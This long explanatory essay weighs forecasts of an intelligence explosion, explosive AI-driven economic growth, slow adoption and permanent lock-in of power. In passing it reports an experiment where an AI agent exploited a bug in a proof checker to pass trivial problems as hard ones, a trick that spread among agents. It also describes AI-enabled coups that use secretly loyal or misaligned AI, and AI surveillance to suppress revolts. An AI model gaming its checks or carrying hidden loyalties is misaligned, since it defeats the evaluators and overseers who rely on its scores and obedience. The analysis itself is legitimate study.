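To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year. A threefold improvement is about 1.6 doublings, so r would be 1.6 if total research effort doubled every year over the same period, and 0.8 if it doubled every six months. The pace of improvement is fairly well documented, but nobody has a good count of useful research effort, and a modest error in estimating it can change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

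The best-known estimates come from Forethought, a research group in Oxford. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that r could plausibly be above 1. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden built a fuller model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They started with an r of about 1.4, based on historical data on image recognition. They raised this figure to include kinds of progress not covered by the data, and lowered it because improvements should get harder to find near the limits. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

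At r = 1.2, progress accelerates mildly, with each doubling taking 0.87 times as long as the last. At 0.4 each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last, and at 3.6 only a sixth as long, so the data are consistent with almost any outcome. Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with different assumptions and estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

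The limit on software is even less certain than r. Davidson and Houlden estimated it by interviewing people about how much more efficient than the brain software could become. In an online discussion of the paper, the reply to one critic concedes that the true uncertainty is far wider than the model allows, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. If the range also extended downwards, small explosions would become more likely too.

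This model covers only software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add two more loops in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI-run factories make more of them. The software loop is likely to start first because a company can install better code on its existing machines in a day, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

### Experiments, ideas and the burden of proof

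AI researchers need to run experiments as well as think, and experiments need scarce computing power. Suppose half of a research project's time goes into thinking and writing code, and half into waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over half as long as before. Speeding up that work further can never make the whole project more than twice as fast as it was originally.

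Those who expect an explosion reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments and can learn more from small ones. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more tests. But the most important tests may require models nearly as large as the best ones, since some methods work only at small scale. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied the question in 2025 with data from four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, researchers could largely substitute for computing power. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, they found that extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips. The answer therefore depends on an assumption that outsiders can't easily check.

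David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, raises a different objection, that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Similarly, Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the research effort behind it grew eighteenfold.

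This shows that each doubling takes more effort than the last, but r already accounts for that. From 1971 to 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times. If total effort grew at about the same pace, r for chips was roughly 5, far above the threshold for acceleration. Chip capacity did not explode, because people did the research and better chips did not create more engineers. Drug research looks much less promising, so AI software could fall on either side of that threshold.

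AI could also supply extra researchers quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and better algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run eighteen times as many AI researchers after little more than a year, partly by spending more money. The human workforce behind Moore's law took more than four decades to grow by the same factor. But thousands of AI copies would often try the same ideas, and they would still have to share computing power for experiments.

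Thorstad also asks what exactly is growing. If chip capacity doubles every two years for fifty years, it rises by a factor of 33 million, but machines would be 33 million times more intelligent only in a very unusual sense of the word. He points to fields such as chess, where exponential growth in computing has brought only steady gains in performance. One reply is that a feedback loop does not require individual systems to become vastly more intelligent. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. This helps explain how research could speed up, but it is a weaker claim than Good's and leaves open whether the result would be AI++.

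The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Thorstad holds that the hypothesis is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad's demand is fair to anyone who predicts that curve, but it has less force against Davidson and Houlden's more modest possibility of three years of progress in one year. A government would still have to prepare for that, even if AI never became as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

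### Four routes and seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could all operate at once, though many participants in the dispute treat self-improvement as the only one. One route is to keep scaling up computing power, data and models. It is the easiest to forecast because it has a long record, though nobody knows how much ability the extra computing power will add. Another is a new kind of algorithm or hardware, which is almost impossible to forecast.

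Superintelligence could also emerge from a group. A company of a million AGIs might outperform any human organisation even if none of them were a genius, much as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. But human groups gain a lot from having members with different skills, and researchers do not yet know how far near-identical copies of one model can do the same.

The fourth route is self-improvement. AI can write better code for AI or design better chips. It can also produce data to train its successors, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing against itself. Groups of AI systems can divide up their work and use the time saved to specialise further. Weak forms of self-improvement already exist. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation AI models perform constantly, and has improved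 chip circuits.

Genewein and colleagues then list seven frictions that could slow or stop progress, along with what might overcome each one.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | High-quality human text runs out | Simulations and data that AI produces |
| Resources | Money, chips or energy cannot keep pace | Revenue from AI and greater efficiency |
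| Current methods | Large neural networks prove insufficient | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Many AI researchers and better choices of experiment |
| New concepts | AI trained on human ideas cannot form its own | Learning directly from the physical world, or large groups of AIs |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably score superhuman work | AI that writes tests and helps human judges |
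| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

Difficulty forming new concepts would limit how original AI can be. Genewein and colleagues ask readers to imagine a modern language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think such a model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If AI has to discover new concepts through physical experiments, it could improve itself no faster than those experiments allow. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not settle whether AI can form new concepts, because people had already stated the problems using human concepts.

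Evaluation is a more immediate difficulty for a feedback loop, because a laboratory can let AI improve AI only if it can tell which changes are improvements. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. If the same thing happened in AI research, scores could rise sharply while the systems barely improved.

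These frictions affect different fields at different times, which supports Genewein and colleagues' suggestion that the future may be better described as a series of large changes than as one step. A proof can be developed and checked on a computer, but a new battery has to survive years of use, and researchers testing a new drug have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. Even if AI software improved very suddenly, mathematics might change within months, chip design within a few years and medicine later still. People outside the laboratories could then experience a single intelligence explosion as several upheavals. The suggestion is weaker if AI learns to simulate chemistry and biology well enough to skip most experiments, but Genewein and colleagues doubt that it can do this for complex organisms over long periods.

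### What the evidence of 2026 adds

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives unusually direct evidence about the pace of AI research. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The paper reports the loss of OpenAI's past models on the company's own computer code. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an earlier discussion among OpenAI staff, they valued this test because the company knows that its code is not on the internet, so a model cannot score well by having memorised it.

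METR calculated from these figures that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), notes that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. These laws relate loss to the amount of computing and data, and each further improvement normally requires more of both. OpenAI added that AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

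An intelligence explosion might look like this early on, but other causes could produce the same figures. OpenAI may have used far more computing power, found better data or benefited from one very good human idea. The simple model gives some reason to suspect one of these causes. At r = 1.5, with a first doubling of 12 months, AI research would take almost three years to become seven times faster, and OpenAI's change took less than a year. This comparison is rough because loss is not the same as S. A company that suddenly gave much of its research to AI could also see a jump. Progress would be steadier after a one-off jump, whereas a feedback loop with r above 1 would keep accelerating.

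Lower loss does not reliably mean better research either. A model with very low loss is very good at continuing text, but no formula converts that into the ability to choose a promising experiment. METR's time horizons, which have grown rapidly, are a closer measure of practical ability, though they do not identify the cause of the growth. For Sarma and colleagues, the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that planners revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. Only the laboratories can measure this well, and competition gives them a reason to keep the results private.

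Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who used to work at Epoch AI, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. One of his long-standing reasons is that the data behind r make it hard to tell whether better software came from more researchers or more chips, because AI companies added both at the same time. If chips were mainly responsible, a large number of AI researchers sharing the same chips would achieve much less than estimates of r imply.

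Erdil also doubts that AI can take over research long before it takes over other work. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), he and Matthew Barnett argued that besides reasoning, researchers run equipment, coordinate with colleagues and decide what is worth doing, and that a machine with all those skills could do most other jobs too. AI research is well suited to automation because much of it takes place on computers and yields measurable results. But Epoch found that recent models stop at their first attempt and miss the most important results, which suggests that AI research also requires some of the skills they lack.

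Despite these doubts, Erdil estimated a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He and those who expect an explosion soon therefore disagree mostly about which outcome is more likely. A government that accepted his figures would still need to plan for an explosion that could come within a little over two years.

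## Copied labour, economic growth and the pace of adoption

Erdil doubts that AI research will advance far faster than other work, but he takes seriously the possibility that AI will make the whole economy grow ten times as fast as it does now. The two claims are separate, because even AI that had stopped improving could transform the economy if firms could run enough copies of it. The size of the turning point for most people depends on how much copied labour affects output and how soon firms use it.

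### Farming, industry and what might come next

Growth in world output has sped up sharply at least twice, after people took up farming and after they industrialised. The economist Robin Hanson treats these as changes of "growth mode", a period in which output doubles at a steady pace. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted three modes to estimates of world output over two million years. The figures below come from his May 2000 revision.

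| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The date for industry is late because Hanson's model treats that change as gradual and still under way in 2000, when output was doubling about every 15 years. The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If another mode of growth brought a similar jump, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

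The evidence for this is thin. Hanson had 54 data points, only two of them from before 10,000 BC. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he was the first to study economic output over such a long period, and he relied mainly on figures that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population estimates. The main problem is that there have been only two changes of mode from which to predict a third, and more data would not solve this. Hanson adds another comparison by treating the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting, but brain size is not an economic quantity.

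The forecast also depends on which curve Hanson fits. A simpler model with four modes fits the data nearly as well, and it puts the next doubling time between about three weeks and four years. Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold. In the abstract of a later version, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within the next century.

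Growth may instead have accelerated continuously, with no separate modes. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* allows for both readings of the record. A forum discussion, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, considers the hypothesis that until the twentieth century the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy. Annual world growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If that pattern had continued, growth would reach 30% within a few decades. But growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady since about 1900, so anyone who expects the acceleration to resume needs to explain why it stopped.

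### When output can buy more workers

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the end of accelerating growth to falling birth rates. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output further. From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer but no longer increased the population, which ended this feedback loop.

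Economists call an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because firms can invest in them, but adding machines alone brings diminishing returns. A company that keeps buying laptops eventually has more than its workers can use. If AI can do the workers' jobs too, the company can invest in more labour as well as more laptops, and labour becomes accumulable again.

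A standard formula for output shows the difference:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers, human or AI, and K is the stock of machines and buildings. Doubling only K multiplies output by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. Doubling K and L together doubles output. If technology also improves, output more than doubles, because every factory can use the same new design at once. That output funds an even larger increase in workers and machines, and the growth rate rises.

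AI workers could also multiply much faster than people. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective computing power kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, ten billion copies of an AI system could run for every one that runs today. In practice, much of that computing power might instead go to larger models or research.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show that output could grow explosively even if technology stood still. Let s be the share of output that people invest and c the cost of the computing that replaces one worker. When the economy grows at a steady rate g, the stock of AI workers equals the yearly addition to it divided by g, and the same is true of machines. Putting both into the formula above, and ignoring wear and tear, gives

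g = constant × s ÷ c^0.7

With American figures for workers and capital, growth exceeds 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive", if c is below s^(10/7) × $150,000. That limit is about $15,000 when the investment rate, s, is 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the actual cost was also about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If the brain performs ten times as many, growth in this model falls from 30% to about 6%. But they expected computing costs to halve about every two and a half years, and so to fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

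Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results follow trivially from the "knife-edge" assumption that doubling every input exactly doubles output. If output rose by slightly less, perhaps because good land is scarce, growth would eventually slow. This is a fair criticism of the model without new technology, but it is weaker once AI also does research. Using evidence on how much harder new ideas have become to find, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate as long as doubling the physical inputs raised output by at least 60%. They also argue that land and energy leave room for output to grow about a hundredfold, enough for almost eighteen years of growth at 30% a year.

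Forecasters who accept the mechanism still disagree about the odds. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%, the product of a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a chance of over one in three that explosive growth follows. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. The economists in a survey that Davidson cites were far more cautious. All of them thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. However, the questionnaire gave growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI.

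### Wages before full automation

Faster growth would not necessarily raise wages. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more complex tasks. The economists simulate four scenarios, which differ only in how quickly this happens.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Output | Wages |
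|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly with output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, then a long tail of hard ones | Keeps growing as capital catches up | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

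Wages can collapse while people still do some tasks that machines cannot. In Korinek and Suh's model, labour stays scarce only if capital per worker exceeds the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks. At the start, machines can do 61% of tasks, so the ratio is 61 ÷ 39, or about 1.6, and capital per worker is 4.6. If the capital stock did not grow, the ratio would reach 4.6 when machines could do 82% of tasks. Beyond that point, too many people compete for the remaining tasks, and an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra unit of capital. With their numbers, the wage then falls to a little over a third of its starting level.

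Investment can prevent this by making labour scarce again, as it does from year 9 in the last scenario. Society could also reserve some jobs, such as priest or judge, for people. But a fixed supply of land or minerals makes the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that such resources earn a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even with business-as-usual automation.

The model's typical household owns capital as well as selling its labour, so it becomes much richer while its wage collapses. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital. A cleaner with no savings would lose most of her income, and people whose work nobody needs might also lose political influence. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes that policy has to be adaptive because the four scenarios it summarises differ so much. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that governments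 can adjust workforce policy as they observe job losses and changes in productivity. In the aggressive scenario, though, a government would have only about three years before wages collapsed.

Korinek and Suh assume a pace of automation rather than predict it. They simulate what would follow if machines could do every task within five or twenty years. Many economists doubt that the last tasks will be automated so quickly.

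### Weak links

Computers already do some tasks millions of times faster than people, but the economy has not grown to match. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls tasks like this decision "weak links", because the slowest essential task limits overall output.

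He had developed the idea earlier with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. In their model, growth depends on tasks that are essential but hard to improve, so even nearly complete automation might not make growth explode. Growth could explode if AI did every task in both production and research.

A simple example treats output as the harmonic mean of the speeds of all tasks. If AI does a share a of the tasks x times faster and the rest stay the same, output becomes

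Y = 1 ÷ (a/x + 1 − a)

Speeding up half the tasks a hundredfold only about doubles output, as with the research project that spends half its time waiting for experiments. Speeding up 95% of the tasks by the same factor multiplies output by about 17.

This calculation keeps the same number of workers on each task. A firm that needs far fewer bookkeepers could move some of them to slower tasks. With the best possible division of the same workforce, output is 1 ÷ (a/√x + 1 − a)², which is much higher.

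| Share of tasks AI does 100 times faster | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers can move freely |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times | 12.8 times |
| 95% | 16.8 times | 47.6 times |
| 99% | 50.3 times | 84.2 times |
| 100% | 100 times | 100 times |

Free movement is one reason Erdil and Besiroglu find much larger gains. They calculate that if AI did 90% of tasks at almost no cost, and all the freed workers and machines moved to the other 10%, output could rise a hundredfold. Real workers fall between the two columns. A bookkeeper can't become a nurse overnight, but over ten years a country can train more nurses and fewer bookkeepers.

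The result also depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The harmonic mean corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, and at lower values weak links limit output more. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3. At that value, output would rise by only about 18% if AI instantly did unlimited amounts of all the cognitive work that now earns a third of national income. At 0.75, output would more than triple. The 18% figure assumes that nobody moves to other work. If all the displaced people and equipment moved and were just as productive there, the gain would be nearly 80%.

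Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated. The estimate depends on a measurement they call "heroic", in which they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks businesses had automated in each year.

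They then simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole. Incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the existing trend, and growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite just before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) agrees with Jones that large gains are likely to take time, even if AI keeps improving rapidly.

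Critics answer that the simulations assume slow automation. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the wider disagreement largely to the weight economists give to bottlenecks.

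The two sides have more in common than their forecasts suggest. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, automating tasks at a steady rate produces slow growth at first and extremely fast growth at the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern. The two sides disagree about when, or whether, machines will be able to do tasks such as calming a confused patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building.

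### AI as a normal technology

Weak links would slow growth even if every firm adopted AI as soon as it became available, and no firm adopts it that quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful applications with it and getting people to adopt them. A laboratory can release a better language model every few months, but developers need longer to turn it into a dependable product because they learn what goes wrong only when people use it. Adoption usually takes longest, since firms also have to change their staff training, contracts and habits.

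Electric power is their main precedent. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity for about forty years. At first, owners replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power around the building. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. This required different management and new buildings, and better motors would not have sped up the construction.

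Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool made by Epic, a hospital software company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. A hospital that has had this experience has good reason to test the next tool for a long time, even if it is much better. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), written with Stephan Rabanser and others, they found that recent gains in AI agents' capabilities had brought only small improvements in reliability. An agent might complete a task once and fail at it the next time. The models in that study are older than those of autumn 2026, but an employer still has to check the work of any agent that fails unpredictably.

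This argument can hold even if AI is highly capable. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every mathematical proof credited to AI in 2026 and still expect schools and construction firms to change slowly. The argument is most persuasive for work that involves the public, the law or physical equipment.

The main reply is that capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could do much of the work of adapting a firm to it. It could rewrite the firm's old software, draft new procedures and teach staff to use them. In his case for explosive growth, Davidson already assumes that AI would speed up the adoption of new technology as well as its invention. Genewein and colleagues cite an early example, in which AI translated the 500,000 lines of code behind Bun, a tool for programmers, into another programming language in under two weeks. Conversions of that size are one reason firms put off replacing old systems.

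Slow firms may not hold back an economy for long either. A new company can build its work around AI from the start and take customers from an older rival that is slower to adopt it. The same could happen between countries, and Davidson notes that one country willing to remove the obstacles would be enough. Governments have found it hard to keep valuable technology from spreading. England banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smuggling was so common that the government gave up the policy in the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think regulation is more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it.

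These replies are strongest for work done on computers. AI can rewrite a hospital's software, but it cannot license itself to prescribe drugs or decide who pays when a patient is harmed. Legislators and courts settle these matters, and they may want several years of evidence first. They may also never agree to hand over some decisions, which would make those decisions permanent weak links.

### Adoption in 2026

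People have taken up AI far faster than American factories took up electricity. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). In October, Alphabet reported that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two totals overlap, but each is more than a tenth of the world's population.

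User numbers are weak evidence of AI's effect on the economy, though, because they count someone who asks for a recipe once a week the same as a lawyer who drafts contracts with AI all day. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point with a survey from August 2024, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The electric motor also spread more slowly than chatbots because a factory owner had to buy and install it, while a chatbot needs only the phone or computer that its user already has.

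Two studies of programmers come closer to measuring what AI does to output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled. The share that the firm later had to undo did not rise, so the developers do not seem to have met the target with obviously bad code. But a proposed change is only one step towards a product, and a target for the number of changes gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller ones.

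Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. The harmonic mean can produce similar numbers. If coding is 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the whole process becomes 1.3 times as fast. The other 64% would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it.

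The result fits both the weak-link model and Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which firms have not yet reorganised around faster coding. If firms are slow to reorganise, releases should catch up as they learn, but if the remaining tasks are hard for AI, releases will catch up only when AI can do those tasks. Downloads responded weakly, which suggests that people's time and attention also limit how much new software they take up, however cheaply firms can produce it.

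### What would separate the two camps

National growth figures will probably not settle the dispute soon. The two futures that Jones and Tonetti simulate do differ early, with growth of about 2% a year in one and 6% in the other by 2030. If American growth stayed above 5% for several years, and the economy was not just recovering from a recession, the view that AI is a normal technology would be hard to defend. But growth of 2% in 2030 would not rule out explosive growth later, because in both Jones and Tonetti's model and Erdil and Besiroglu's, most of the acceleration comes when automation is nearly complete.

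A better measure is the delay between when AI can do a job reliably and when most firms depend on it for that job. If institutions set the pace of adoption, the delay should stay long however capable AI becomes. If AI can do the adapting, the delay should shorten with each generation of models.

Software is the easiest place to look for this, because programmers already use AI heavily and few laws restrict that use. Researchers could repeat Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study every year. If releases and downloads began to rise as fast as coding activity, AI or the firms using it would be clearing the bottlenecks. If better models kept producing more code but hardly any more finished software that people want, Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be much stronger. Hospitals would be a harder test. If a diagnostic system that had worked well in trials spread to most hospitals within two years, even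 law and professional caution would not be slowing AI to the pace at which electric power spread.

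## Why the outcome might be permanent

Some writers think that decisions made during the transition to AI that surpasses human intellect could be much harder to reverse than past choices about technology. One actor might become too strong to overrule, AI might keep an institution's aims fixed long after its founders die, or people might gradually lose the means to change anything. By contrast, societies have often reversed their earlier choices about technology. Manchester, for example, scrapped its last trams in 1949 and brought trams back in 1992.

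All of these would be forms of lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes stable for a very long time and hard to reverse. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) define lock-in by what an extremely well-informed observer could predict. Before lock-in, the long-run outcome is uncertain even to that observer, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has a real chance. Lock-in can be good or bad. Human extinction would qualify, and so would a ban on torture that was almost certain to last a million years.

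### A lead too large to overrule

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. In 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs, but it never held such an advantage, because its stockpile was small at first and its main rival, the Soviet Union, tested a bomb only four years later, in August 1949. A lead in AI would be decisive only if it grew faster than rivals could close it, or if its holder quickly turned it into something more durable.

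A lead can grow even when both sides follow the same path. Suppose one country is six months behind another. If AI ability doubles every 12 months, the leader's AI is always about 1.4 times as good. But if the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5, the leader's AI is twice as good after 18 months and almost five times as good after 22.5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the same point about economies, where accelerating growth turns a small head start into a larger and larger relative advantage. Whether AI would improve this way depends on how much it speeds up AI research.

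A country with better software would still have to build weapons, factories and power stations to defeat an army, and the bottlenecks that slow economic growth would slow this too. But a country that was only briefly ahead could use the time to claim resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might secure rare minerals, or put huge solar farms on the high seas or in space while the law there was still unclear. They compare this to the expansion of Russia, which grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology, and remains powerful largely because of that territory.

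A small group could also seize power inside its own country. So far, even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Robots and drones trained to obey one person would not refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns of AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI whose makers have hidden its loyalty, and small groups with sole access to the most capable systems. A company's engineers might, for example, secretly train a military system so that it would still obey them years after the army bought it.

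In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter doubts that the plotters would stay in charge. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI was misaligned, with aims its makers did not intend, it could keep the power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could still end a democracy, and its citizens would be no freer under the AI.

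No company has an obvious decisive lead so far. The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index, although their unreleased models could be further apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend keeping power spread out by placing data centres and chip production in several democratic countries and giving many parties access to the best AI. They also want developers to train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power. Developers would have to settle hard cases in advance, such as what a military AI should do when a president's order may violate the constitution. A group that already controlled the strongest AI could remove these safeguards, so they need to be working before any group gets that far ahead.

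### Institutions that do not age or forget

Even a ruler who controlled the world would grow old, and a successor might want something else. A series of posts on the blog Cold Takes argues that this may be the most important century in history, partly because AI could make societies stable for billions of years. *Weak point in "most important century"* names this idea, called lock-in, as one of the weakest parts of the series because no detailed technical report supported it. The blog had linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later wrote a much fuller case with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman.

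Finnveden and colleagues start with why past regimes ended. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before Germany lost the war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Other regimes fell to revolts, or changed when new technology favoured new values. Leaders' deaths may matter less than people assume. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would rule for only four more years. To last, an institution would therefore have to deal with rivals and rebels as well as old age.

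Preserving its aims would be the easiest part. Writing preserves founders' words, but nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they think of genetic engineering. An AI that had learned the founders' views in detail could answer new questions, and computers can copy it exactly. Suppose that each copy of a binary digit has a 1% chance of corruption in a year, and that a computer compares the copies every year and restores the majority value. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong in a given year is

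3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. With seven copies it is about 1 in 3 million, and with 21 about 1 in 30 quadrillion. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies on different continents, where one earthquake could not destroy them all.

Exact copying does not stop an AI from changing its aims as it learns. For difficult decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an unchanged copy of the original AI, or giving many copies the evidence in different orders and following the majority. It is harder to keep the copies' judgments independent when the same argument might persuade them all. A sufficiently cautious institution, they answer, could keep its AI away from such arguments by halting work in philosophy and, at the extreme, technological progress. The institution's aims would then be very stable, but it might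 never learn how to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

The institution would also have to prevent revolts. In 2022, according to Finnveden and colleagues, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, one AI watching one person day and night would cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. If that trend continued, the yearly cost would fall to between $290 and $14,600 after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution would mainly need to stop people from building rival armies or escaping into space.

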